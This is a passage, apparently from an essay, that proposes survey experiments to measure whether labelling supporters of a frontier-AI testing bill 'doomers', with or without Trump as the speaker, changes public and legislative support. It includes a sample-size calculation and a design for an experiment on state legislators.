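Wood's result is the closest to Trump's use of "hoax", since both labels are used to deny that a claim is true. It suggests that "hoax" alone would have little effect. "Doomer" is closer to the stereotypes that Bashir's group studied, because it describes a kind of person. It could make voters reluctant to be associated with a rule's supporters, even if they like the rule. The climate study suggests that a word can affect one party and not the other, but its two terms differ slightly in meaning. A Republican who had just lived through a cold winter might reasonably doubt "warming" and accept "change".

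### How to test "doomer"

An argument against a rule, an insult to its supporters and a cue from a political leader normally come together, so a direct test would have to separate them. Researchers could describe a bill requiring the government to test frontier models before release, then randomly assign people to one of five groups.

| Group | What people read after the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing more |
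| 2 | An unnamed executive says the bill would slow American companies down |
| 3 | The same, but the executive calls its supporters "doomers" |
| 4 | Trump makes the statement that group 2 read |
| 5 | Trump makes the statement that group 3 read |

Everyone would then say whether they supported the bill and whether they trusted its supporters. The difference between groups 2 and 3 would measure the effect of the word, and the difference between groups 2 and 4 would measure the effect of Trump. If the difference between groups 4 and 5 were larger than the difference between groups 2 and 3, the word would have a larger effect when Trump used it. A second version could have a critic call the bill's opponents "accelerationists". The researchers should also repeat the questions a week later, because the effects of a short message often fade.

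The sample would have to be large. For a good chance of detecting an effect of size d on a bill that about half of people support, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

people. For an effect of 5 percentage points, that is 1,600 in each group, or 8,000 in all. Finding out whether Republicans and Democrats react differently is harder. To detect a 5-point difference between the parties' reactions, the researchers would need about four times as many people, or 32,000.

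Even that experiment would leave out legislators, whose votes matter most. A senator may worry about being called a doomer in a primary campaign even if the word has no effect on voters. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and researchers have run experiments on them before. Researchers could ask them to choose between two bills that are identical except that a critic has called one a "doomer" bill. If enough legislators replied, their choices would show whether the word makes politicians more cautious.
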